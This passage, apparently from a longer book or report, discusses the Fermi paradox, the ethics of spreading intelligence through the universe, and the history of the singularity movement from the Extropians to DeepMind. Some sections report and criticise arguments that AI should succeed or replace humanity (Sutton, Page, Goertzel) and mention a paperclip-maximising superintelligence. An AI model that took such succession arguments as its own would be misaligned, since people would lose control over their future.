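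Armstrong and Sandberg's paper makes the paradox harder to explain, because if probes can travel between galaxies, a civilization in any of millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. Searches for waste heat, which Dyson suggested, have also found nothing definite. In 2015 a team led from Pennsylvania State University reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies in infrared data from a NASA satellite was radiating more than 85 percent of its starlight as waste heat.

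Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in their 2018 paper "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" that there may be no other civilisations to find. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the number of stars, the share with suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. Using a single best guess for each factor often produces an estimate of many civilisations in the galaxy, but it ignores that some of the factors are uncertain by many powers of ten.

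"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, where the expected number of civilisations is the number of stars multiplied by nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all of them gives an average of 100 civilisations. But if the nine values are drawn at random many times, about a fifth of the galaxies come out empty, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average can therefore be 100 even when there is a good chance of no civilisations at all.

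"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. These estimates reflect the range of scientific knowledge and opinion, and the fact that we see no other civilizations. An empty sky is therefore not surprising, given how little we know, but this doesn't show that the universe is empty. The estimates depend mostly on the enormous uncertainty about how easily life begins, and finding life with a separate origin on Mars would change them a great deal.

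Robin Hanson and three colleagues gave a different answer in 2021. They asked why humanity has appeared so early, given that the universe is under 14 billion years old and many small stars will burn for trillions of years. If evolution must complete about six very unlikely steps to produce a technological species, the chance of finishing by a given date rises roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a planet with twice as long has about 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear much later than ours.

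Hanson and his colleagues' explanation is that new civilisations can appear only before a deadline. Some civilisations, which they called "grabby", expand quickly, change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no new ones can appear, so any civilisation in an unoccupied region must be early. We don't see the grabby ones because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 90 percent of light speed, its first settlers would reach us only about 110 million years after its first light, ignoring the expansion of space. At half of light speed, they would arrive a billion years after the light, and we would very probably see them coming.

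In this model, grabby civilisations arise about once in every million galaxies and already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If humanity's descendants expanded too, they would meet one in roughly a billion years. They would get a small share of the four billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's table, because other civilisations would have settled the rest first. The argument is weaker if small stars can't support complex life, since it would then be less surprising that humanity appeared when it did. Humanity is also the argument's only data point.

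Other explanations assume that civilisations are common but don't expand, or that we can't see them. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses the possibility that they are hiding from us, as if we lived in a zoo. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could easily miss one another, even if every Earth-like habitable planet produced one. Such lifespans explain the absence of radio signals better than the absence of self-copying probes, which could keep spreading after their makers had died out.

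*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that exponential growth is unsustainable for any civilisation. That must be true in the long run. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,550 years and the whole galaxy's about 1,300 years after that, long before a ship could cross the galaxy. But a civilisation could spread without growing that fast. One that sent out a few ships every thousand years would have had time to settle the galaxy many times over.

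According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), advanced civilisations may be dormant. Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might store its resources and wait for the universe to cool. But while it waited, stars would burn up much of the available energy and distant galaxies would drift out of reach. A civilisation that planned to wait would therefore have good reasons to gather these resources first, and we would probably notice.

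Like Kurzweil, John Smart expected a singularity, but he thought advanced civilisations would retreat into ever denser computers instead of spreading through the universe. Smart observed that the most complex things in cosmic history have taken up less and less space, from galaxies to planets to brains to computer chips. He expected this to continue until minds lived in computers almost as dense as black holes.

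Lloyd's calculations give this limited support. A one-kilogram computer squeezed into a black hole could perform no more operations per second than the one-litre version and would hold far fewer bits, about 4 × 10¹⁶ instead of 2 × 10³¹. Its advantage would be that signals could cross it in about the time one operation takes, but it would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Larger black holes last much longer, but nobody knows whether anyone could use one as a computer.

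Smart's explanation also requires every group to stay small, because a single expanding group could spread self-copying probes through the galaxy within millions of years. The explanations based on hiding, sleep and restraint have the same weakness. The view that civilisations are extremely rare avoids it, and leaves open whether ours could spread.

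## Would it be good to fill the universe with intelligence?

Known physics seems to allow intelligence to spread across billions of galaxies, but that is not a reason to send it there. The people who want this disagree about why, so an expansion that satisfied one of them could be a disaster to another. Nick Bostrom bases his argument on the number of happy lives the universe could hold. Kurzweil values intelligence itself, and several AI researchers regard machines as humanity's rightful heirs.

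### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so every year of delay means fewer such lives. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, by assuming that it contains 10¹³ stars and that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

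Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star is less extravagant than it looks, because the Sun gives off enough power for nearly twice that many human brains. Machines running the minds would need to be only about half as energy-efficient as a brain, though most stars are dimmer than the Sun. His lower estimate assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star instead of simulated people, and it still puts the loss at more than 10 trillion lives for each second that colonization is delayed.

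The argument assumes that these lives would be worth living, that the value of a life doesn't depend on how many others exist, and that a happy life in the distant future is worth about as much as one today. It also assumes that creating a happy person is a benefit, which many philosophers deny.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. If galaxies stay usable for a billion years, starting ten million years late wastes 1 percent of that time, whereas human extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and more if the galaxies last longer. The reachable universe is also shrinking, but it takes about 55 million years to lose 1 percent of it, which leads to a similar answer.

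By Bostrom's arithmetic, delaying advanced AI by ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Anyone who wants to hurry because of the cosmic stakes has misread his paper. Most writers now use the paper's title phrase, "astronomical waste", to mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion, according to an entry of the same name in an online guide to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

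### Is intelligence valuable in itself?

In his book, Kurzweil looked forward to "dumb matter" becoming "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", a phrase that *Maisonneuve* magazine quoted in a 2010 report on the singularity movement. He also expected more beauty, creativity and love. These may not always come with intelligence, so we need to ask which of these qualities would make the expansion worthwhile.

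In a well-known example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a superintelligence has the single goal of making paperclips. It would need to be excellent at physics, engineering and planning, and it would spread through space to get more matter to turn into paperclips. Much of the universe would then contain extraordinary intelligence and almost nothing that anyone cares about. Someone who valued intelligence only for its own sake would have to consider this a good outcome.

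Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, replied that the example assumes a mind that maximises a fixed reward. He preferred a theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising and outgrowing itself as the world changes. He also complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a terrible outcome is possible, then discuss it as if they had shown it to be likely.

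The complaint is reasonable, but his own alternative has a similar gap, because a mind that outgrows its first goals may not adopt better ones. If the hope is that intelligent beings will come to want worthwhile things, those things are the reason to fill the universe, and intelligence is only a means to them.

### Machines as heirs

Marvin Minsky took up Moravec's idea of "mind children" in a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" His answer was "Yes, but they will be our children." He thought we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to make sure their struggle is not wasted.

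Goertzel argued that helping to create higher intelligence has value in itself, just as helping other people does, because the new minds would feel "growth and joy beyond human capability". He hoped some humans would continue in their present form, much as ants and pigs do now. But he told *Maisonneuve* that, if necessary, he "wouldn't hesitate to annihilate" himself in favour of "some amazing superbeing". He has the right to make that choice only for himself.

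Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, by AI or by people enhanced with it, is inevitable.

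Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't show it would be good. Death from old age has been inevitable so far, and people still try to postpone it. Sutton adds that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them. But proud parents usually also care how their children turn out, so the comparison supports designing the machines carefully at least as much as it supports giving way to them.

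### Page, Musk and the bootloader

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, quarrelled with Elon Musk over this question. Musk told the story again in an interview for the podcast *God Coded* on 1 December 2026. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, Musk often stayed at Page's house, where they talked about AI. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, not only machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans, and Musk asked which side Page was on. Musk says this finally led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

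Musk now runs a competing AI company and has sued OpenAI, so he has reason to tell the story in his own favour. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, gave a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He described Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, when he argued that an animal's suffering should not count for less because the animal isn't human. Page's charge of speciesism would be fair if machines could suffer or be happy and Musk disregarded their feelings because they were machines. But people can object to being replaced without claiming to be worth more than whoever replaces them.

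Musk's view of humanity's role has shifted. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* compares the 2014 post with one from April 2025, in which he repeated the idea without saying he hoped it was wrong. By October 2026 he was suggesting that being a bootloader could count as success if it meant spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026). He still warned about the dangers of AI.

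In the December interview, Musk said that machine intelligence would eventually exceed all biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he did not think people should therefore disappear, and he still counted himself on the human side. He argued that humans should remain as a safety net, because they have proved that they can survive on Earth, while nobody knows yet how robust digital minds are. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that he put the chance of a superintelligence killing all or nearly all people at more than zero. He would most like the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which friendly AI systems look after people and help them flourish.

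Musk does not contradict himself by expecting machines to dominate and hoping that they treat people well, but he gives only weak reasons for preferring a future with people in it. A safety net is worth keeping only until the machines prove reliable. The interviewer asked him why human consciousness should be worth more than an advanced AI's if God did not make people in his image. Musk answered that there was a good chance God did, according to INFOVATICANA's *Elon Musk* (2026). He then compared this to people making Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, in their own image. But if resembling its maker gives a being special value, Optimus would have some too.

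Musk also says that all his companies exist to expand the future "light cone" of consciousness, the region it could ever reach. In some reports of the interview, the phrase is "human consciousness". He and Page disagreed about whether the word "human" belongs there.

### Would anybody be there?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a society of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". If value depends on experience, such a society would be worthless however far it spread.

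The philosopher John Searle raised this objection against Kurzweil, arguing that making a computer more powerful is different from making it conscious. In his view, a computer can simulate thinking without having any experiences, just as it can simulate a storm without getting wet.

Chalmers has probably given the best reply. He imagines surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Your behaviour would never change, and you would go on saying that colours look vivid. If your experience gradually faded, you would be completely wrong about your own mind even though your reasoning worked perfectly. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single cell would have removed it. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the final, artificial brain would be conscious.

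This supports the view that a faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious. It is much weaker evidence about machines with a different design, and the most efficient machines for settling galaxies might have little in common with a brain. Bostrom's argument doesn't require conscious machines, because his lower estimate counts only biological people. That estimate is 10¹⁵ times smaller but still enormous. The case for succession by machines does require them to be conscious, unless its supporters think knowledge or beauty is valuable even when nobody experiences it. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one could ever see either, but few people would give up humanity for that.

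Conscious machines would create a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds might have much stronger claims to resources than people do. They could be produced in vast numbers, each able to live well on very little, or a single mind might benefit from resources far more than any human can. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, Page's accusation becomes harder to dismiss, and filling the universe with such minds to do our work could be a crime on the same scale.

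### Does creating happy people help anyone?

Bostrom counts every happy person who never exists as a loss, but a person who never exists can't miss anything. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, leaving a galaxy empty isn't bad for anyone.

Bostrom considered the view that only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, matter. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this was comparable to the harm from poverty or disease, and would not completely outweigh other concerns. But he thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some people already alive would survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps because of a singularity or a cure for ageing. They would have a strong reason to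 want that technology soon.

Someone who hopes to live forever has much more reason to hurry the arrival of advanced technology than someone who wants to protect the next billion years. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. If advanced technology would save everyone who lived to see it, and only present people counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If all possible future people counted, a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

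Neutrality about new people has serious problems of its own. A government's choice of energy policy, for example, affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, almost everyone alive may owe their existence to that choice. If the policy has ruined the climate, they can't say it made them worse off, because under a better policy they would never have been born. Yet it seems to have been the wrong policy.

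Consider a couple choosing between having no child, having a child with a happy life, and having the same child with a much happier life. If adding a happy person is neutral, having the child seems to be exactly as good as having no child, whichever life the child has. The two lives would then be equally good, but the much happier one is clearly better. Defenders of neutrality have to explain what "neutral" means if not "equally good".

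The view that we should maximise total happiness avoids both problems but has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose 10 billion people each have a happiness of 100, for a total of one trillion. Ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a happiness of 1 each, have a total ten times as high, so on this view the second world is better. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in 1984, called this the repugnant conclusion. It has practical importance in a universe with room for enormous populations.

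The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of giving priority to the distant future, acknowledges that population ethics is a young subject. In a passage quoted in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser 2023), he treats Parfit's book as its turning point and describes earlier discussion as sporadic. According to *The New Moral Mathematics*, a critical essay on his work, his case for a large future civilisation depends on contentious claims in population ethics. Supporters can reply that they don't need to be certain, because the number of possible lives is so large that even a fair chance that creating happy lives is good should influence what we do.

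### Small chances of vast outcomes

That reply creates a problem if very small probabilities count too. If an action improves the chance of creating 10³⁸ happy lives by one in 10²⁸, it adds 10 billion lives on average. Anyone who simply multiplied probability by value would choose it over saving everyone now alive. But nobody could tell whether an action had raised or lowered a probability by so little. Yudkowsky called a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no evidence can get such a person's wallet by promising a large enough reward.

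Ignoring all tiny probabilities doesn't work either. Suppose a company could disregard any risk below one in a million. It could then run 10,000 separate processes, each with a one in two million chance of killing everyone. Together they would carry a risk of about one in 200.

Most advocates answer that the relevant chances aren't tiny. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe this century at more than 80 percent, which could still leave a risk of almost 20 percent. One person can usually change that risk only slightly, but a single vote in a national election also has only a slight chance of changing the result. This is a good defense of work that probably reduces a known danger, but not of a plan that depends on a long chain of guesses about other galaxies.

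Thorstad, who also criticised the argument for an intelligence explosion, argued that removing this century's risk of extinction would bring an enormous gain only if the risk later fell to almost nothing and stayed there. If the risk were 20 percent every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise the average to five.

Supporters often expect expansion into space to make humanity safer, because no single disaster could destroy a civilisation spread across many worlds. Musk wanted a colony on Mars for a similar reason. But according to Arena Magazine, Demis Hassabis pointed out to him in 2012 that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Distance would protect settlers from asteroids and nuclear war, but not necessarily from other intelligent beings. By this argument, safe AI has to come before expansion.

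### Empty land

Bostrom's word "waste" has an uncomfortable history. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke wrote that land left wholly to nature "is called, as indeed it is, waste". Colonists used arguments like his to justify taking land from Native Americans, claiming that European farmers would use it more productively. Bostrom also writes of "colonization" and describes unused energy as a common endowment that is going to waste.

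Colonialism was wrong mainly because of what it did to the people who were already there. Nobody lives on Mercury, and collecting light from an uninhabited star does nothing similar. This is a strong reply to the comparison with colonialism for places that really are lifeless, but settlers would have to check before they started building, and self-copying probes might not be designed to stop.

The reply is weaker for planets where intelligent life might evolve later. In Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising in the regions they occupy. If the loss of our possible descendants is a tragedy, so is the loss of the descendants those new civilisations would have had. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness could answer that we would produce more of it in the same space, but that is very close to Locke's argument.

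Filling empty space could also be unfair to some people on Earth. The self-copying factories in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would multiply so quickly that whoever started first might control most of the solar system's energy before others could respond. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space and calls its exploration "the province of all mankind", but its drafters were not thinking about companies with self-copying machines.

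Some people would object even if nobody lost anything. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every animal and plant just before dying. Many people feel this would be wrong, even though it would harm no other human. It is harder to feel the same about destroying an asteroid, but a plan to rebuild nearly every planet within reach would leave very little of the universe unchanged.

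### Better as well as longer

MacAskill has since argued that survival is only part of the task. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in his series, distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe that leaves a future of almost no value, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if we survive. As an illustration, he supposes that we have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that the future would be only 10 percent as good as the best possible one if we did.

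On these figures, making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 percent, for a gain of 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the future perfect without changing the chance of survival would add 90 percent with a probability of 80 percent, for a gain of 72 percent. The second gain is 36 times as large. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future after survival, the ratio is

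S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

The result depends heavily on F. If a surviving civilisation would reach 80 percent of the best possible value by default, the two gains would be equal. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues for a low figure because only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one. A civilisation could be peaceful, rich and happy and still lose most of the possible value by mistreating digital minds or dividing up space badly. It could also choose the wrong population. If total happiness is what counts, a small number of very happy people might lose almost all the possible value, but on some other theories a vast number of moderately happy people would lose it.

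This improves on the simple case for filling the universe, because it doesn't count size alone as a benefit. If digital minds were miserable, a larger civilisation would just mean more misery. MacAskill also declines to describe an ideal future, since we know so little about what it would be like. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with different moral views can flourish, and society makes major decisions carefully while keeping many options open.

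He thinks progress on flourishing is probably harder to make than progress on survival, and considers this the strongest objection to his approach. Preventing an engineered plague is at least a definite task. His more practical suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them controllable, and setting rules for space and for the rights of digital beings.

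There would be time to debate such rules before anyone launched a probe to another galaxy, because a delay of a thousand years would shrink the reachable universe by less than a millionth. But everyone capable of launching a probe would have to agree to wait.

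## How did the believers become a movement?

The singularity movement grew out of a space club, a small magazine and a few e-mail lists, mostly in California. It had almost no money for its first decade. Some of the people on those lists later advised, inspired or funded companies that build today's AI systems.

### From space colonies to the Extropians

In 1975 Keith Henson, an engineer, and Carolyn Meinel founded the L5 Society to promote the giant space colonies proposed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep its position with little effort. Members planned to disband the society at a meeting at L5, but in 1987 it merged with another space group instead. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* lists Marvin Minsky, Isaac Asimov and Freeman Dyson as members and treats the society as a forerunner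 of the later movement. The essay is hostile and gets some dates wrong, but Henson did write for the second issue of the magazine *Extropy*, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*.

Two philosophy graduates in Los Angeles, Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, started the magazine *Extropy* in the autumn of 1988. They printed fifty copies of the first issue, according to *The Subculture*. O'Connor, who came from Bristol, later changed his name to Max More as a reminder to keep improving. Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and called people who shared their outlook Extropians.

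In *Extropy*, More set out principles that numbered five by the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion included spreading into the universe "without end". Spontaneous order meant that free markets and voluntary agreements would organise society better than governments could. In a lexicon of Extropian words, which he was still updating a decade later, More also proposed a colony called Extropolis, possibly at L5 (More, 2001).

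The two founders set up the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held its first conference in 1994, with Hans Moravec as the main speaker. Minsky took that role in 1995. That spring, McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that the institute had about 360 paying members and that another 500 people read its mailing list. It operated from an upstairs room in More's apartment, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists an annual fee of $30 for Americans, and at that price 360 members would have brought in about $11,000 a year. McClellan also learned the Extropian handshake, which one member liked to finish with a leap towards the stars.

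The mailing list, which began in 1991, mattered more than the institute. An online archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds 256,000 messages from 20 years, or about 35 a day. Participants included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, and Hal Finney, who later received the first bitcoin payment. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalled that the novelist Charles Stross took many of the ideas for his singularity novel *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. More added that he and Bell had started with no money, long before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of their movement.

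*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) reported polls of people on the list taken early that year. More than 80 percent of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 percent called themselves libertarians or some kind of anarchist. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, though 21 percent expected no single event of that kind. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough guide to the membership.

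Hughes belonged to a rival group, the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom had organised it in 1997 for people who wanted to improve human beings through technology but did not share the Extropians' politics. Many of its first supporters were European. By 2010 it had 6,000 members, according to *Maisonneuve*, a Canadian magazine.

### A word for people who act

The word "singularitarian" also came from the Extropians. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* credits it to Mark Plus, who was born Mark Potts and wrote for the early issues of *Extropy*. The usual date is 1991, which is plausible but poorly documented. More's lexicon lists another word Plus invented, "evoluture", from June 1991, meaning an organism that evolved rather than being created, but it still didn't include "singularitarian" at the end of 2001.

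At first, a singularitarian was someone who thought technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean someone who acted on that belief. In April 1999, when he was 19, he invited Extropians to join a new mailing list for bringing about the singularity as fast as possible. The invitation, Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST*, repeated three complaints about the old list: people there rarely discussed what to do now, lacked the resources to do it, and posted too many poor messages. He would approve each member himself and wanted people with time, brains, influence or money. The pool of potential members seemed "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", so he would relax his standards for any slightly interested millionaire. Members could not use the list to debate whether a future was desirable in principle.

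*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". A singularitarian also had to see the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, and anyone who thought it was also the Apocalypse should keep that belief to themselves. Finally, a singularitarian had to believe that the singularity would happen to everyone, which ruled out people who wanted to become gods alone but not those who expected it to exterminate all of humanity, including themselves.

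Yudkowsky insisted that he had no authority over other singularitarians. When somebody on the Extropians list suggested calling them "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap. But he still had a lot of influence, because he had written the principles and decided who could join the 1999 list.

In February 2000 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, short for Shock Level Four. He named it after his scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly. Someone at level one is comfortable with virtual reality, someone at level two with the end of ageing, and someone at level three with human-level AI and copying minds into computers. Level four is the singularity. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written by someone who was on both lists, recalls that SL4 split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking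 ideas, above all AI. The two groups stayed on good terms. In 2002 SL4 held its live chats on the Extropy Institute's server, and Yudkowsky thanked the institute for it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made money from an internet business and paid for much of the institute's early work. His strategy paper, *The Plan to Singularity*, gave a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. He had no employees to build anything, and in its early years the institute consisted of little more than the SL4 mailing list.

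### The forecaster and the activist

Ray Kurzweil was already well known as an inventor and for his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* when he began to speak about the singularity at futurist meetings in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky sometimes asked him from the audience whether the singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it. According to *Maisonneuve*, Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained on SL4 that Kurzweil was using the name "Singularity" to sell the idea that progress would simply continue as it had for a century.

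The believers disagreed about whether anyone's actions mattered. Kurzweil argued that progress follows a curve even through wars and depressions. If so, people can prepare for the singularity but can't do much to change it. Yudkowsky thought it might turn out wonderfully or kill everyone, depending on how the first superintelligence was designed. On that view, a small group could make an enormous difference, which gave it a reason to raise money.

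In 2004 Yudkowsky's institute timed a publicity campaign about dangerous AI to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. Kurzweil, then about to publish *The Singularity Is Near*, became an adviser to the institute and later joined its board. *Maisonneuve* explains this as a bargain in which the institute gained his fame and connections and he gained the activists' approval. The first half is convincing, but the second is less so, since Kurzweil had sold plenty of books without the activists. The two sides could also work together without agreeing on much, because both wanted more people to take the singularity seriously. In his book Kurzweil called himself a singularitarian, meaning someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. This was closer to Plus's meaning than to Yudkowsky's.

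Peter Thiel, a friend of Kurzweil's, provided much of the money. He had co-founded the payment company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In 2006 he offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations to the institute, and in all he gave it about $1.6 million. By comparison, the 360 Extropians of 1995, at $30 each, paid about $10,800 a year.

### The Singularity Summits

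Thiel also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, which the institute ran every year from 2006 to 2012. The first took place at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More spoke, and so did two prominent sceptics, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Two years later, a reader of Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type who had been there complained that the programmes had become less interesting and the tickets expensive.

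More than 900 people came to the fourth summit, in New York in 2009. The speakers included the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, the psychologist Gary Marcus and David Chalmers, who developed his talk into his 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion. They gave the subject a respectability that SL4 could not. Speakers were not necessarily believers, and Marcus later became one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine report on the struggle for control of DeepMind, Thiel told the audience that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

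The last summit was in San Francisco in October 2012, with Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the speakers. The institute then sold the event and the Singularity Institute name to Singularity University. In January 2013 the institute, which had tried to define singularitarians, dropped "Singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

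### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur who ran prize competitions for private spaceflight, read *The Singularity Is Near* on a trek in Chile and decided to start a school. He and Kurzweil held the founding meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley on 20 September 2008. Google's co-founder Larry Page and the centre's director, Pete Worden, both spoke. The organisers asked everyone to keep the plan secret. An IBM researcher who had spoken at the meeting described the day on his website, but the post soon disappeared, according to Rough Type.

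Kurzweil announced Singularity University at the TED conference in February 2009. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, the school charged $25,000 for nine weeks and expected about 40 students to stay in dormitories at NASA's Ames Research Center in its first summer. Google and Microsoft gave it money. It was never accredited and never awarded ordinary degrees.

By 2012 it was receiving 2,400 applications a year for 80 places and had begun to offer short courses for executives. The Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012) describes a three-day course at a film studio in Los Angeles. In one morning exercise, the reporter worked on solving world hunger at a table that included the second-richest man in Mexico. Elon Musk attended the course, as did Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's self-driving car project. One investor thought the $5,000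 he paid was cheap compared with his Harvard business degree, but he also thought the speakers were glossing over the ethics and regulation of what they described.

The singularity had become a small part of the programme. Students and executives mostly heard about fast-moving technologies, such as 3D printing and gene sequencing, and discussed how to use them to help a billion people. Thrun told the reporter that he expected a gradual change, already well under way, rather than a single event. The school spread the name far beyond the mailing lists, but someone could finish a course there without hearing much about Good's argument or Yudkowsky's fears.

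In February 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of the school. It reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had stolen money, and that managers had discriminated against staff because of sex or disability. By then, Google had ended its $1.5 million-a-year grant to the school.

### How the circle reached the AI companies

Beyond its connection with the school, Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on software that understands ordinary language. By Kurzweil's account, he had asked Page to invest in a company he wanted to start, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. The job put the movement's best-known forecaster inside one of the richest companies in the world. The most important advances at Google came from other teams, though, and his hiring doesn't show that the company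 based its research on his forecasts.

The summits were more important to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Legg already knew people in the singularity circle, and the Singularity Institute had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine intelligence. He took Hassabis to the 2010 summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Hassabis has said that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess.

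Thiel provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, a reason that another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography calls bizarre. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and supported Yudkowsky's institute, invested in the two later rounds. He wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he ended up with about 1 percent of the company. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, the early investors made about 50 times their money.

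Thiel and Legg had both spoken or written about their beliefs, but whether Hassabis expected a singularity in 2010 has to be inferred. He went to the summit to raise money, and *DeepMind and Google* describes him as less fervent about AGI than Thiel was.

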